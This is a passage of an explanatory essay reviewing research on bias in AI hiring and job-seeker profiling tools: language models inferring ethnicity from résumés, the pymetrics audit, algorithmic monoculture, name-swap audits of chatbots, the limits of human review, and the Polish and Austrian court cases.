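Employers who want to avoid these difficulties often remove identifying details before anyone reads a résumé. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested how much of a candidate's background a language model can still recover. Earlier research had attributed this to the languages candidates list, which an employer can easily delete. The study therefore gave every candidate the same language entry, professional English, and examined what the model could infer from the rest of the résumé.

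Researchers wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in all. The versions differed only in a section on community work, activities and interests. One version of each résumé was neutral, and the others gave explicit, moderate or faint clues that the candidate was Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese. The researchers then asked nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to name the candidate's background or answer that they couldn't determine it.

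The models recovered the intended background in 76% of cases on average. With explicit clues, every model was right every time, so those cases alone would not have shown any difference between the models. With faint clues, accuracy ranged from 9% for the weakest model to 69% for the strongest. Random guessing among the five groups would be right 20% of the time.

These results show that a language model can recover information deleted from a résumé, but not that it uses that information to judge candidates. When Chen and Xiao asked models for a suitability score out of 100, any consistent difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points. Most models also shortlisted everyone, but that result is uninformative because every résumé met all the mandatory requirements and few candidates were at risk of rejection. Testing borderline candidates would better show whether background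 affects decisions.

The models were fairly small, with 8 to 36 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). Larger models may well be better at picking up faint clues, so the 69% is not an upper limit.

### A gap created by forcing a choice

Chen and Xiao also showed how easily a test can find discrimination that isn't there. They asked the models which of two equally qualified candidates was better. When the models had to choose one, minority candidates were selected at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates, which an auditor applying the four-fifths rule would call severe adverse impact. The gap disappeared when the models could declare a tie.

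When the models had to choose between equal candidates, they overwhelmingly picked whichever came first. They also tended to choose a résumé with an additional section over the same résumé without one. They chose the longer résumé in 65% of these comparisons when the section was neutral, and in 59% to 63% when it suggested a background, including an Anglo one. Chen and Xiao interpret this as a preference for fuller résumés rather than for any group. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models rated at least 94% of the pairs equal.

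Auditors should therefore show models each pair of candidates in both orders, let them declare a tie, and report how often they do. The age gaps that Bone and colleagues measured should get a similar check, since their models also had to pick one of two candidates.

A forced-choice result can still matter to an employer that requires a model to rank every candidate. The employer can let the model mark candidates as equal, then put the tied candidates in random order.

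### Hiding, dropping or correcting

Blind screening is cheap and legally safe, and the diploma example shows that leaving a trait out can remove more than half of a gap. It is most useful where a recruiter might react to a name, and less useful against a model that can infer the trait from the rest of the résumé. Deleting the section on activities and interests would remove the clues in Chen and Xiao's test, but also volunteer work relevant to some jobs. An employer still needs to keep the data on protected traits that it hides from the model, because it can't measure gaps between groups without them.

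Dropping proxies for a protected trait works when there are only a few. Prince and Schwarcz argue that with large amounts of data, banning the obvious proxies makes a model rely on less obvious ones, such as combinations of shopping and browsing habits. They discuss two stricter rules from insurance. US health insurers may use only four facts to set prices, including age and smoking, and New York's regulator has warned life insurers against using outside data with no demonstrable causal link to mortality. Prince and Schwarcz doubt that a short list of approved facts would suit most other fields. Such a list could suit a public employment service, which makes similar decisions about everyone and already uses few inputs. For employers, a duty to give a plausible reason for each of the most heavily weighted criteria would be easier to meet and would catch a model that rewards candidates for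 the films they watch.

Some legal scholars would limit the influence of proxies instead of banning them. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers develop caps on that influence over time. Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, proposes a cap on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one fact reduces uncertainty about another. When half the people are over 50, there is one bit of uncertainty about which age group a person is in. In the example with 500 places, learning whether the uncorrected model selected someone removes 0.28 bits of that uncertainty, while learning whether Pope and Sydnor's method selected them removes none.

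An advantage of Swisher's test is that it doesn't require finding the one criterion responsible for a gap. But it measures only how closely the result and the trait are associated, so it can't distinguish a stand-in for the trait from a relevant criterion that one group meets less often. With 250 places, the corrected model's results would also contain some information about age, even though its weights are right. A high figure is a good reason to investigate, which would require refitting the model with the trait included.

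Pope and Sydnor's approach is therefore the most informative choice for an organisation that builds its own model and has records of past outcomes. Even if its lawyers advise against using the corrected scores, the organisation could compare the diploma's weight with and without age in the model to see how much of it is due to age. An employer that buys access to a language model can't do this, because it has no weights to refit. It can instead remove details that the job doesn't require, then test the model on borderline candidates whose résumés differ only in clues to a protected trait.

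## What audits of hiring tools have found

Auditors usually test a hiring tool in one of two ways. They compare how often it selected real candidates from each group, or they give it invented applications that differ only in a detail such as the name. A tool can pass one test and fail the other. For example, pymetrics scores how people play games and doesn't use their names, so swapping names would reveal no gap. Yet Bommasani and colleagues found large racial gaps in its recommendations to some employers.

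One audit covers 4.2 million applications by about 3.4 million people. It was the first study to follow the real decisions of one vendor's software across many employers.

### Gaps position by position

With all positions combined, every large racial group has an impact ratio above 0.8. The results differ when the researchers follow US guidelines and test each position separately.

| Group | Selection rate, all positions | Impact ratio, all positions | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact against the group | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
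|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |

The researchers tested only the 772 positions, out of 1,746, where at least 30 candidates had stated their race. The 10.6% refers to 82 of those 772 positions.

Anyone who tests hundreds of positions will find some statistically significant gaps by luck. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the results it accepts. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, where a p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the tool really treated the groups alike. It then finds the last one that meets the condition

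p ≤ 0.05 × i/m

where i is its place in the order and m the number of tests, and accepts every result up to that point. With 772 tests, the hundredth smallest p-value would have to be about 0.0065 or less, instead of the usual 0.05. The correction reduced the number of positions with adverse impact against Black candidates from 136 to 82, and against Asian candidates from 75 to 47. The uncorrected figures still matter to employers, because a regulator can investigate a single position without testing all the others.

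About 31% of Black candidates and 19% of Asian candidates applied to at least one position with adverse impact against their group. If pymetrics had recommended them for those positions at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more applications from Black candidates and 29,320 more from Asian candidates would have advanced. The positions identified as having adverse impact had many applications, partly because a gap of a given size is more likely to be statistically significant in a large pool.

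Adverse impact against Black candidates occurred in 17% of the computing and mathematical positions tested for it, but in only 3% of those in sales. Gaps between men and women were much rarer. There was adverse impact against women in 17 positions and against men in one.

### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose that a tool screens 100 Black and 100 white candidates for warehouse jobs, and the same numbers for finance jobs.

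| Job | Black candidates who pass | White candidates who pass | Lower rate divided by higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.625 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

The tool fails the four-fifths rule in both jobs, and both gaps are much too large to be due to chance. But the pooled rates are equal at 55%, so an auditor who looked only at those would report no gap.

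Pooling positions can also produce a gap that doesn't exist within any of them. For example, one job might have a selection rate of 80% for every group and another a rate of 20%. If 80 of 100 white candidates apply for the first job, 80 of 100 Black candidates apply for the second, and the rest of each group apply for the other job, the pooled selection rates are 68% and 32%, although the two groups have the same rate within each job. Testing each position separately avoids this error, which could lead to false accusations against vendors, and can also reveal gaps that pooling hides.

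Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, uses warehouse and finance jobs to explain how pooling positions can hide gaps that run in opposite directions. In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with the researchers, Sarah Bana says they found roughly this pattern. However, only four positions had adverse impact against white candidates, so there were few large gaps in the opposite direction to cancel out the 82 against Black candidates. Pooling probably hid those 82 mainly by mixing them with hundreds of positions where the gaps were small.

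pymetrics had published pooled audits that found no adverse impact. It also tries to remove bias from each model, and a study it funded confirmed that seven of its models had been trained under a constraint against adverse impact. A model can meet such a constraint on the data its builders use and still fail with the people who later apply. An employer buying a tool should therefore ask for results from its own positions. Bommasani and colleagues point out that official guidance on New York City's bias-audit law seems to let vendors merge data from several employers, which would produce the kind of average that hid these gaps.

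### What the recommendations leave unknown

About 60% of candidates did not state their race, and employers could choose not to let pymetrics ask. The researchers expect that they underestimated the total harm, because the missing data left some affected candidates uncounted and some positions with too little data to test. That is reasonable for the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if candidates who state their race score differently from those who don't.

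The data also contain no measure of job performance, so nobody can tell from them whether the candidates the models rejected would have done well. The researchers therefore could not test whether a model with adverse impact was still job-related, or whether another model would have served the employer equally well with a smaller gap.

Many of the candidates lived outside the United States. Only 16% reported living there, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London. The four-fifths rule is still a useful measure for their applications, but failing it does not mean that an employer broke the law in the place where the job was located.

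The data also do not show what causes the gaps. Bana guesses that some behaviour in the games is a proxy for race. One game measures appetite for risk by having people pump up balloons, and she notes that risk looks different to someone living in poverty. She also suspects that the current employees whose data trained the models were not very diverse.

Stanford HAI writes that the tools "increase racial bias", but the study can't establish an increase because it has no record of how recruiters would have treated the same candidates. Bommasani and colleagues mention for comparison an experiment in which Kline and colleagues estimated that there was discrimination against Black names in 7% of jobs. That experiment compared equally qualified invented applicants, while the pymetrics figures compare real people who may differ in many ways, so the two sets of figures can't show whether software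 or recruiters are fairer.

### Rejected by every employer

When someone applies to several employers, pymetrics reuses their game results, though they probably expect separate assessments. Forty-two of its models served more than one employer, and a candidate scored twice by the same model before the results expired got the same score both times. This happened to few candidates, but different models can also give high scores to similar play, so one set of game results can lead to rejection by many employers.

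To measure this, the researchers calculated how often people would be rejected everywhere if each position decided independently. For someone who applies to k positions, the chance is

(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

where s₁ is the share of candidates that the first position recommends, and so on. If every position recommends half of its candidates, which is close to the pymetrics average, the chance of rejection everywhere is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, with four applications and 0.1% with ten. The researchers' own baseline uses the actual rate at each position.

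They then repeated the calculation for the experiment by Kline and colleagues, treating applications that shared a name and the other tested details as if they came from one person.

| | Rejected everywhere, 4 applications | Rejected everywhere, 10 applications |
|---|---|---|
| pymetrics, observed | 10% | 4% |
| Independent decisions that each pass half of candidates | 6% | 0.1% |
| Kline and colleagues' employers, observed | 29% | 3% |
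| Independent decisions at those employers' rates | 33% | 6% |

In the pymetrics data, more people were rejected everywhere they applied than would be expected if the decisions were independent, whatever the number of applications. In Kline's older experiment, the rates differed from what independent decisions would produce by no more than chance could explain. Pymetrics candidates were about twice as likely to pass each screen as Kline's applicants were to hear from an employer, yet after ten applications about the same share of each group had been rejected everywhere.

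Bommasani and colleagues suggest that centralised software may explain the difference. That is plausible, but some of the excess in the pymetrics data could come from real differences between candidates. Real candidates differ in ability, so careful employers would tend to reject some of the same people even if they never shared a tool. Kline and colleagues removed that source of agreement by designing their invented applicants to be equally appealing. Without performance data, nobody can say how much of the excess it explains.

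Most candidates (84%) applied only once through pymetrics, and only 522 people sent exactly ten applications, so 4% of that group is about 20 people. The figures cover only applications to pymetrics clients, so a person rejected every time may have found a job elsewhere.

### Twenty-five applications instead of ten

pymetrics models always give the same result for the same game data, so the researchers could test whether applying to more employers would have helped candidates. They picked 1,000 candidates at random and obtained results for 939 of them from 495 models. Each of the 939 would have been recommended by at least 52 models, or about 11%.

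Because nobody applies to 495 kinds of job, the researchers also ran a more realistic test. For each candidate, they listed the models that had scored at least one of the same people as a model that had actually scored the candidate. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. They then drew models at random from each list and found that it took 25 per candidate before fewer than one candidate in a thousand would be rejected by all of them. It would have taken 10 if the models had made independent decisions.

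A recommendation only means that a recruiter will see the application, so a person would need to submit more applications than this to be reasonably sure of an interview. Candidates also can't easily spread their applications across vendors, because they often don't know which vendor an employer uses until they have applied.

### Whether a shared tool wrongs the people it rejects

Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote the pymetrics study, had already argued with several co-authors that shared tools raise a moral problem of their own. In their view, a single employer that uses a poor test may be foolish, but it does not necessarily wrong the people it rejects. Nobody is entitled to have an employer choose efficiently, as long as it does not reject people for a reason such as race.

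When most employers in a field use the same test, the people it misjudges lose a large share of their opportunities, and that harm needs a better justification than one employer's convenience. This argument applies even if those people share no protected trait, so a tool could satisfy every group fairness measure and still be open to the objection. In a later version, Creel argues that excluded people could reasonably reject the system if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer people. She prefers that each firm add some randomness to its screening.

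Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that sharing an algorithm doesn't change the number of people without jobs. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without a job whether employers use one algorithm or 90. A candidate rejected by one employer can still be hired by another with the same ranking, because once the first employer has hired its favourite, the runner-up becomes the next employer's favourite.

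A shared algorithm may still leave out different people than separate algorithms would, perhaps a whole racial group. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that either arrangement could be worse for a particular group, depending on how biased the algorithms are. Separate algorithms could protect a group because 90 of them are unlikely to have the same prejudice. But Hedden and Raghavan show that people can miss out even when no algorithm ranks them low. If 90 employers each hire a different favourite and all rank the same woman second, she will get no job.

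They also consider the view that fairness requires giving everyone a chance in proportion to merit. Suppose one candidate should ideally have a 90% chance of a job and another 10%. A shared rule that always picks the stronger candidate gives them chances of 100% and 0%, which is closer to the ideal than the 50% each would get from a system that amounts to tossing a coin.

Hedden and Raghavan's reply is convincing about total unemployment but less so about screening. Because pymetrics recommends everyone who scores above 0.5, the number of recommendations isn't fixed, and similar models can leave more people with none. Hedden and Raghavan answer that passing a screen is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job. That is often true, but the objection then depends on who is eventually hired, which the pymetrics data don't record.

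Another part of their reply does not apply well to pymetrics. They answer the worry that a shared algorithm would exclude the same people year after year by saying that any decent algorithm takes account of new qualifications and recent work. But pymetrics scores only the stored games, so a candidate who earns a diploma a month after playing gets no better score from the same model. Shorter reuse periods, or a chance to play again, would address this worry without requiring employers to buy different tools.

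Hedden and Raghavan think a stronger objection to a shared algorithm is that it wastes information. They describe a model by Peng and Garg in which many employers use equally accurate algorithms that make unrelated mistakes. As the number of employers grows, it becomes almost certain that only the best candidates get jobs, because an able person who gets a low score from one algorithm will get a high score from another. If all the employers use the same algorithm, they all repeat its mistakes. A vendor could combine many algorithms into one and keep most of this benefit, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether that is practical.

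### Tests with names on language models

Auditors usually can't get a language model's decisions about real candidates from employers, so they test the model on invented candidates. One of the best-known early tests is Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024). They used three embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. They added names to 554 real résumés, compared them with 571 job descriptions, and selected the 10% of résumés most similar to each description.

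White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men's names did better than Black men's in all 27 combinations of model and occupation. These percentages count tests with a significant difference and do not measure how large the difference was. The models are also old now, and employers can use chatbots that work quite differently.

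A more recent test by Gao and colleagues compared models' answers for paired names. Only pairs in which the two names get different answers can show bias. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers for 1,396 of 24,024 racial pairs, choosing the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs amounts to a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. The same model favoured men, while ten of the twelve later models tested for sex bias favoured women.

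| Model | Released | Yes answers, white minus Black names | Yes answers, men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 points | +1.92 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | no clear gap | −5.80 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 points | −1.85 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 points | −0.84 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 points | −2.12 points |
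| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | no clear gap | no clear gap |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 points | −0.67 points |

Most of these gaps are too small to break the four-fifths rule. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted about 91% of candidates, so its racial impact ratio was about 0.98. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which accepted about 28% of women and 22% of men, giving men an impact ratio of 0.79.

Gao and colleagues think developers' later training overcorrected an earlier bias and then moved closer to neutral. That would fit the results for the OpenAI models in the table, but the study didn't test this explanation, and its only evidence about older models comes from GPT-3.5-turbo. Two of the nine racial gaps in favour of Black names are no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

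### Why the tests disagree

Wilson and Caliskan got the opposite racial result when they changed only the list of names. In the main test, the white names appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text, a ratio chosen to reflect the US population. When they used white names that were as rare as the Black ones, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. Much of the original gap may therefore have come from how common the names were. A Black candidate with a rare name would be at a disadvantage either way, but an auditor who wants to know whether race itself affects the model's results needs names that are equally common.

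Names are also only one clue to a person's background. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a medical study that reviews this research, Tonneau and colleagues compared different clues to the same group identity in 14.8 million prompts. The size and direction of the measured bias depended on the clue. A model that treats names equally could still treat people differently because of their dialect or club membership.

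Auditors must also decide what to compare a named résumé with. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) used copies with no name. One Gemini model rated an underqualified résumé lower when it had a Black, Hispanic or white name than when it had none, while other models rated some named résumés higher than the nameless ones. Comparing each group with the nameless copy could make the Gemini result look like bias against all three groups, when the lower ratings may be a response to having any name.

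Audit results can also depend on whether a model is asked for a score or a yes-or-no decision. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, gave four models 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India and asked for several kinds of judgement. After the researchers removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100, but it still shortlisted the candidate every time. A yes-or-no test like Gao's could similarly miss bias that lowers scores without changing many decisions.

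When a model compares candidates side by side, the order in which they are listed affects its choice. All four models in the study by Roy and colleagues were more likely to choose the stronger of two résumés when it came second, and two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first. Chen and Xiao's models showed the opposite pattern, so an auditor can't correct for order with one standard adjustment.

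Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested how much of the disagreement comes from such choices. An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating aid requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking the requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings.

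The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In hiring, the models shortlisted candidates with Black names and those with white names at rates 0.2 percentage points apart. Candidates at the top of a list gained 0.11 places. This effect was at least as large as that of any group's names, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

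The researchers checked that their method could detect bias by adding artificial gaps to some rankings. They reliably recovered the larger gaps, but not those as small as the ones in dispute. They also averaged results over five models, which can hide differences, as pooling positions can. Both their study and Gao's included Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured Black names by 1.04 points in Gao's study.

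When four applications were identical except for names that suggested different races, the models always ranked them as equal. This is weak evidence of fairness, because the models also ranked applications as equal when they differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Identical applications also make the request look like a test. When asked an open question about its purpose, the models called it a check for bias or fairness 89% of the time. To get useful rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran had to mix stronger and weaker applications and rotate the names among them, so that names from every group appeared on each application equally often.

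The researchers nearly reported a false result. When they reworded the instructions, Black names appeared to lose 0.32 points relative to white ones, but the two groups had been given different applications in that part of the test. When the researchers compared matching applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points, so the rewording had made almost no difference.

The wording of a job advert may affect which candidates a model favours. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that models favoured non-white candidates when an advert used inclusive language and penalised them when it used coded phrases about cultural fit. The test stated each candidate's demographic group directly, so the effect could be weaker when models see only a name. Employers should still test a model with the adverts they use.

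A tool can show no average gap between groups and still score the same résumé differently under different names. Roy and colleagues found no overall difference between surnames linked to India's officially disadvantaged castes and tribes and other surnames. But one model scored the same weakened résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy, and in another case the candidate with the disadvantaged group's surname scored 23 points higher. The researchers picked out these examples after seeing the results, so the examples don't show how often such gaps occur. To catch such cases, an employer could score each résumé under several names and send it to a recruiter if the scores disagree.

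## Whether human review corrects a ranking

Organisations that use scores often point out that a person makes the final decision. That person is supposed to catch the tool's errors and consider facts the score leaves out, such as a candidate's reason for a gap in employment. The reviewer should also have to explain the decision to the person who was scored and be able to change it.

How much human review can correct a ranking depends first on which applications the reviewer sees. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a job and 200 of them could do it well. A tool recommends 300 people, including 150 of the capable ones. A recruiter who reads all 1,000 applications could find all 200. One who reads only the 300 can reject unsuitable people but will never see the other 50 capable candidates. If the employer also audits a random tenth of the 700 rejected applications, it should find about five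 capable people. The audit recovers few of the missed candidates, but it lets the employer estimate that the tool is missing about a quarter of the capable ones.

In all these cases, an employer could truthfully say that a person makes the final decision. Zhao and Wei therefore record separately whether software makes intermediate decisions, such as rejecting candidates before a recruiter chooses among the rest.

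Experiments and field studies have found that reviewers sometimes defer to wrong scores and sometimes ignore correct ones.

### Choosing candidates after a biased recommendation

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested whether people correct racial bias in a tool's recommendations. They recruited participants online in the United States and gave each four hiring tasks. In each task, participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview.

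Of the five candidates, two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version of the experiment. These four were about equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers included him to check that participants were paying attention. All five were men, and their names and memberships of student or cultural organisations signalled their race.

Participants did the first task without recommendations and saw simulated AI recommendations in the other three. One set recommended a white and a non-white candidate. Another favoured one group about as strongly as real language models had favoured white candidates in the researchers' tests. The last recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Participants had to choose three people, so they always chose more from one group than from the other.

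| Recommendations | Chose more white candidates, well-paid jobs | Chose more white candidates, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One candidate from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Leaning towards white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Leaning towards non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

Without recommendations, participants showed no clear preference for either group. When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants followed them almost exactly. For well-paid jobs, the recommendations that leaned towards white candidates favoured them 74% of the time, and participants favoured them 75% of the time. Participants resisted the recommendations only when the bias was most extreme, and then only slightly.

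These figures come from 1,526 tasks completed by 528 people and exclude the 15% of tasks in which participants chose the unqualified candidate. Four minutes was evidently too short for some people to notice that a candidate was clearly unqualified.

Following the recommendations did not lead participants to choose worse candidates, because the four main candidates were equally good. It is reasonable to let a recommendation break a tie between two people who seem equally suitable. The harm appears only over many decisions, when ties keep going to the same group, and each participant saw only three sets of recommendations. An audit of selection rates can reveal this kind of bias, which someone reviewing one case at a time can't easily detect.

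Participants who said that the recommendations had not been important to their decisions were still influenced by some of them. Their choices shifted by an average of just 4 percentage points when the tool recommended only white men for well-paid jobs or only non-white men for low-paid ones, but by 49 points when its bias ran against the stereotype. These participants may have been on guard only against the kind of bias they expected. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with German and Turkish names, in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias.

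Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, and some employers use similar tests in bias training. Taking it first seemed to make choices less stereotypical, by about 13 percentage points in some comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant on its own. This is weak evidence that bias training works as a safeguard.

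The participants were not professional recruiters, and no real jobs were at stake. The researchers found no sign that people with hiring experience behaved differently, but most of them had only a little. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a policy article by the researchers, argues that rules requiring a human in the loop don't solve the problem. The experiment supports this for quick choices between similar résumés, but it is weaker evidence about reviewers who meet the candidate or have information that the tool lacks.

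### Recruiters who search beyond the list

A study of professional recruiters was more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 recruiting jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs and contact about 23 people on average. Since 2023, they have first seen a list of 100 candidates recommended by a model. They can use or skip the list, and can then search the database themselves.

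The researchers calculated impact ratios for women relative to men. For the tool alone, they assumed that Jobindex would contact as many people as the recruiter did, starting from the top of the list.

| How candidates were selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|
| Tool alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiter alone, after skipping the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiter and tool together | 0.85 |
| Recruiter and tool: candidates from the list | 0.79 |
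| Recruiter and tool: candidates from later searches | 0.88 |

Recruiters who used the list chose a more balanced group than the tool would have chosen alone. They improved the balance further by searching for people who weren't on the list. If they could only have approved or rejected recommendations, the ratio would have stayed at about 0.79.

It is less certain that recruiters do better with the tool than without it. The difference between 0.81 and 0.85 is small, and recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed. The tool's recommendations were slightly more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters used them, so these may have been different kinds of job. Kaya and Bogers give the difference as 0.063 in their text, but their table shows 0.041. The larger figure matches the difference between recruiters working alone and the later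 searches.

The study also doesn't show exactly what the recruiters were correcting. Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from them, so they couldn't have counted the women on their shortlists. They may have valued kinds of experience that the model underrated. The model was trained on candidates' reactions to earlier approaches from recruiters, and the researchers suspect that it picked up bias from a time when recruiters could still see names and photos.

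A ratio nearer to 1 doesn't prove that the recruiters chose better candidates. The calculation compares the people contacted with everyone in the database, qualified for the vacancy or not, and Jobindex rarely learns who gets the job. Candidates were no less likely to respond positively when the ratio was higher, so there was at least no sign of a trade-off.

### Caseworkers who ignored the advice

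Caseworkers in Switzerland had the opposite problem. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) describes a randomised trial of software that predicted how each jobseeker would fare after each available programme and suggested the best one. In the participating offices, a randomly chosen half of the caseworkers could see these predictions, and the rest served as a control group. The caseworkers could still choose any programme.

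Caseworkers largely ignored the software's suggestions, so the trial could show little about whether following them would have helped jobseekers. The caseworkers may have had good reasons, since they met jobseekers in person. But Zezulka and Genin cite Swiss research in which caseworkers did no better than chance at choosing programmes, so better advice could probably have improved their choices.

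Behncke and co-authors conclude that caseworkers need stronger incentives to follow such a system. Those incentives could easily lead caseworkers who now ignore the system to defer to it. An agency that praises them for agreeing with the software can't expect them to look hard for its mistakes.

A better tool can also make reviewers less careful. Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did better with a lower-quality AI. They performed worse than inexperienced recruiters when using a higher-quality one. Dell'Acqua calls this "falling asleep at the wheel". An organisation that improves its model therefore can't assume that its reviewers will keep catching the remaining errors.

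Reviewers who disagree with a score often don't improve on it. In Hoffman and colleagues' study, managers who overruled job tests hired people who left sooner.

### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argues that human oversight can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that call for it and found that they assume people can oversee the algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that people mostly can't.

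Green's second criticism is that these policies make flawed tools look acceptable. An agency that would struggle to defend an inaccurate or unfair algorithm can say that the algorithm only advises a human. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker, who had little chance of spotting the error. The promise of review also distracts from whether the agency should use the algorithm at all.

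He proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public should then be able to examine and approve the plan before the agency adopts it.

The Danish study shows that reviewers can sometimes improve on a tool, so Green's doubts about human ability don't apply everywhere. His demand for evidence is still reasonable, because results vary widely with the task and with what reviewers are free to do. Such evidence would also be useful under the EU's AI Act, which has its own oversight duties. Employers would find his proposal for public approval harder to follow than government agencies would, but they could test their review process before relying on it.

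### Three profiles in Poland

Poland's public employment service is an example of what Green describes. From 2014, clerks asked jobseekers a standard set of questions, and software used the answers and other data to assign each person to one of three profiles. The profile determined which programmes the person could join. People in the third profile, whom the software rated furthest from finding work, were eligible for very little help.

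Clerks could change the profile if they thought it was wrong. According to figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The group's researchers attributed this to lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

A low override rate can also mean that a tool is usually right, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Kern and colleagues report that profiling systems in various countries misclassify at least 14% of people. If the Polish system had been as accurate as the best of these and clerks had corrected only one error in ten, they would still have changed more than one profile in a hundred. But the official figure could leave out cases where clerks changed a jobseeker's answers to get the profile they wanted.

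Poland's human rights commissioner challenged the profiling system, and the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it in 2018 because the government had used a ministerial regulation to specify which data the system could use, when the constitution required a statute. The ruling didn't depend on whether clerks reviewed the profiles properly. The government could have passed the missing legislation, but it abolished profiling in 2019.

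### AMAS in court

In Austria, the quality of human review became the central legal question. On 16 August 2020, the data protection authority banned AMAS with effect from January 2021, unless AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. One of the authority's arguments relied on Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person.

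AMS's guidelines left the final decision to advisers. The authority objected that the guidelines were only internal instructions, which nobody outside AMS could enforce, and that advisers with little time for each appointment might routinely adopt the computer's result.

The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020. It held that Article 22 applies only to decisions made without any human involvement. AMS had told advisers in its guidelines to discuss the result with the jobseeker, record any disagreement and decide for themselves. The court considered whether advisers would follow the guidelines to be a separate matter from whether AMAS was lawful.

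That reasoning became untenable in December 2023, when the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. Banks made the lending decisions themselves but refused nearly everyone whose score was too low. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another organisation's action depends heavily on it.

The Court wanted to close a gap in Article 22's protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could call its score mere preparation and would not have to explain how it worked, and the bank usually could not explain it either. Automated decisions of this kind are lawful only if the person explicitly consents, a contract makes them necessary, or a law permits them with suitable safeguards.

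Two weeks later, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, overturned the decision that had favoured AMS. It held, against the authority, that existing law gave AMS enough basis to use personal data to estimate job chances. But the advisers' final say did not settle the question under Article 22, since the banks had also had the final say. Even if training and guidelines kept advisers from relying only on the score, the score could still be decisive.

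The case went back to the Federal Administrative Court, which had to find out what else advisers would consider and how much it would count. The answer was very important because the Verwaltungsgerichtshof found nothing in the law governing AMS that would permit an automated decision.

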